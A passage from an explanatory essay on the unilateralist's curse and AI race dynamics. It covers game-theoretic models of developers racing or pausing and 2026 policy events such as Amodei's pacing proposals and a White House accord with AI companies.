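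A developer may not know what the others think, but she can still allow for the possibility that she is unusually optimistic. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the evidence suggests any benefit. If four people could act, each should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, argues on similar grounds that the unilateralist's curse mostly affects people who ignore their own fallibility. That is true in the model, but it is little reassurance if the people who most need to doubt themselves are the least likely to do so.

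Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether history supports their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra defiance helped. Their argument is also strongest for steps that nobody can undo, whereas the country could have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong.

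Scientists have sometimes managed to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

### Who starts an AI company?

So far the developers in these examples have been no more optimistic than anyone else. In practice, someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to start a company to build it. If the people who do start companies have a 20% chance of misjudging an unsafe system as safe, instead of 10%, the chance that at least one of five developers will release it rises from 41% to 67%.

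In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on this kind of selection. Participants chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and the other entrants lost $10 each. When the ranking depended on skill at puzzles or trivia instead of chance, more people entered and they earned less on average. Most entrants expected the group to lose money but thought they would make some themselves. The effect was stronger when people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled.

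Business founders show a similar pattern. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs in the 1980s, and 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% said the same of businesses like theirs. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to American chief executives and found them more optimistic than the general public.

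This optimism can be expensive. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that after ten years in business, the median American entrepreneur earned 35% less than someone who had spent those years in a paid job. That may partly be because people accept lower earnings to be their own boss. But a later British study by de Meza, Dawson and two colleagues found that self-employed people with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives by how much of their own wealth they kept tied up in their companies. When these executives announced a takeover, their companies lost an average of 0.9% of their market value, compared with 0.12% for other companies.

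None of these studies covered AI companies, and founders of ambitious, incorporated businesses often earn more than employees. Some AI founders also say they are very worried about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he once wondered whether to work in the field. He decided the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who reaches that conclusion can be pessimistic about AI in general but optimistic about what his own company can do.

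### Cutting corners to finish first

The unilateralist's curse arises even among developers who don't care who succeeds. Competition adds a reason to take risks knowingly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports an estimated 16.6% likelihood of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams that differ in skill and choose how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they don't mind a rival winning, to 1, where they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

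If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of:

μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Here μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the safety level can't exceed 1. When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as giving up all precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster in that case.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
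|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These races become more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Surprisingly, they also become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

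These results depend on the assumption that finishing first matters and that taking risks helps a team do so. A team that didn't mind losing would gain nothing by cutting corners. The teams also can't make a deal in which each is careful as long as the others are.

### Stopping only if a rival stops

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it is very hard to enforce such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of two companies that would each stop if the other did.

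In the model, developing AI creates the danger, and a company that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. If companies see immediately when a rival stops, the race ends. Each company continues as long as further work would raise its profits, assuming its rival stands still, by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster over the same period. If another year of work would raise profits by 20%, both companies will have stopped by the time the risk reaches about 20% a year, because each knows that if it stops then, the other will see this and stop too.

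That is still a very high risk, because these companies count a disaster only as lost profits. People who also counted the loss of their own lives would want the companies to stop much sooner.

If news of a stop travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. Trust matters too, because each company may fear that its rival will never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the companies would face a disaster after about a year of racing on average, and each sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Measured in years, the effect of faster news is:

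| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What willing companies do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | They may stop together, or race |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | They race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Companies that learn somewhat faster when a rival has stopped do worse, because each would rather wait for that news before stopping. But if the news arrives very quickly, it helps, because a company that stops first can expect a rival that is also willing to stop to follow soon.

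Fudenberg and Koh and Armstrong and colleagues reach different conclusions about information because they consider different kinds of it. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but may be able to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped.

### When a worse disaster doesn't slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a severe disaster may not make companies slow down if the disaster would hit everyone equally.

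Suppose a system costs 10 to launch and has a 90% chance of bringing its developer a prize of 100. It also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two rivals 2,000. The average result for the developer that launches is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 − 10 = −120

The other developer gets no prize but shares the disaster, so its average result is −200. Launching averages −120, which is very bad but still 80 better than letting the rival launch. If the loss from the disaster were 20,000, the averages would be −1,920 for launching and −2,000 for letting the rival launch. The difference would still be 80, because both developers suffer the disaster whichever one launches.

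This result depends on assuming that if one developer doesn't launch, the other will, with the same risk. If neither launched, both would get 0, which is much better than either outcome. Tan justifies the assumption by considering a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to keep going. But if one side's restraint made the other more likely to hold back, the size of the disaster would matter again.

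In the model, fear of AI can also speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing the disaster but its rival's has a 15% chance. If the disaster costs 2,000, launching first looks better by 180 instead of 80. This extra incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with the severity of the disaster. Both developers may believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

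Tan proposes that governments could guarantee the loser a share of the prize, or make a developer forfeit a large deposit if it launches a system without a safety certificate. In the example with a disaster cost of 2,000, a share of about 49% would be enough to make developers wait until launching was worthwhile for both sides together. A deposit would need to be twice the cost of the disaster to each side, which Tan accepts is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. Smaller deposits could still discourage some unsafe launches.

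### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about governments. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a state that raced wins and zero if a state that paused wins.

The best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. A figure of 2 means a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

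| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is less predictable | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

Between the two figures in each row, a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Mutual inspections could make a treaty possible in this range. A state that is behind has more reason to race. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both pause, the leader should join a pause once the figure reaches 0.4, but its rival should not join until 2.8.

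In Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the catastrophe matters because a state can reduce the risk by pausing. A state that pauses may still win, and then everyone is safe. In Tan's model, if a developer waits, its rival takes the same risk instead. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes all the danger and that someone wins safely afterwards. If a pause made AI only slightly safer, or lasted so long that people missed most of its benefits, fewer states would want one.

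States also act on what they believe about the danger, so an overoptimistic government may race when it would be better off pausing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

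### Proposals to slow everyone down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

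Outside evaluators could catch mistakes that a company's own staff had missed, and they could tell other companies quickly and credibly whether a rival had really slowed down. But evaluators who used the same tests at every company would miss the same problems at all of them.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

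A legal limit would bind every American developer, including the most optimistic, but not Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are no more than six to 12 months behind in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead. The actual delay could be shorter, because people and older models could keep working.

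Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan relies too much on the regulator. He also warned that large companies could write rules that keep smaller ones out. The first concern is reasonable, since a regulator can be wrong too. But if five developers and a regulator each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging an unsafe system as safe, requiring the regulator's approval lowers the chance of its release from 41% to about 4%. If the regulator misjudges safe systems at the same rate, it would also block one in ten of them.

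### Trump, Zuckerberg and the White House accord

Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he promised never to "stifle" AI. Supporters of racing often argue that restraint would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which wrote that a one-sided moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". That is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries could verify.

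Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which shows that a company can hold back without an agreement. But if every company relies on its own judgement, the least worried one still decides when a dangerous system comes out.

On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might find dangers a company had missed, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

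### What companies had done by December

Anthropic had taken the clearest steps. According to Freedom Bunker, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow.

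He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet in November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews but removed a lot from the published report, so the finding is hard for others to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this review was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised.

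Critics doubt how committed Anthropic is to slowing down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. The list includes $500 billion in computing deals and the company's decision to drop its promise to stop if it could not show its models were safe enough. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may give up some of its lead while spending heavily to keep the rest.

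In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei says he wants to set an example of responsible development, and that other companies adopt Anthropic's good practices when job candidates mention them. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

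Other developers kept releasing models. Google launched four between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released two in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI also published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time and proposed that companies use such figures to track the pace of development. If rivals published theirs too, each company could more easily tell whether the others were slowing down.

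At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit. Until a limit applies to every developer, one company's restraint can only partly reduce the risk of an unsafe release. In the example with five developers, if one never releases an unsafe system, the chance that at least one of the others does is still 34%.
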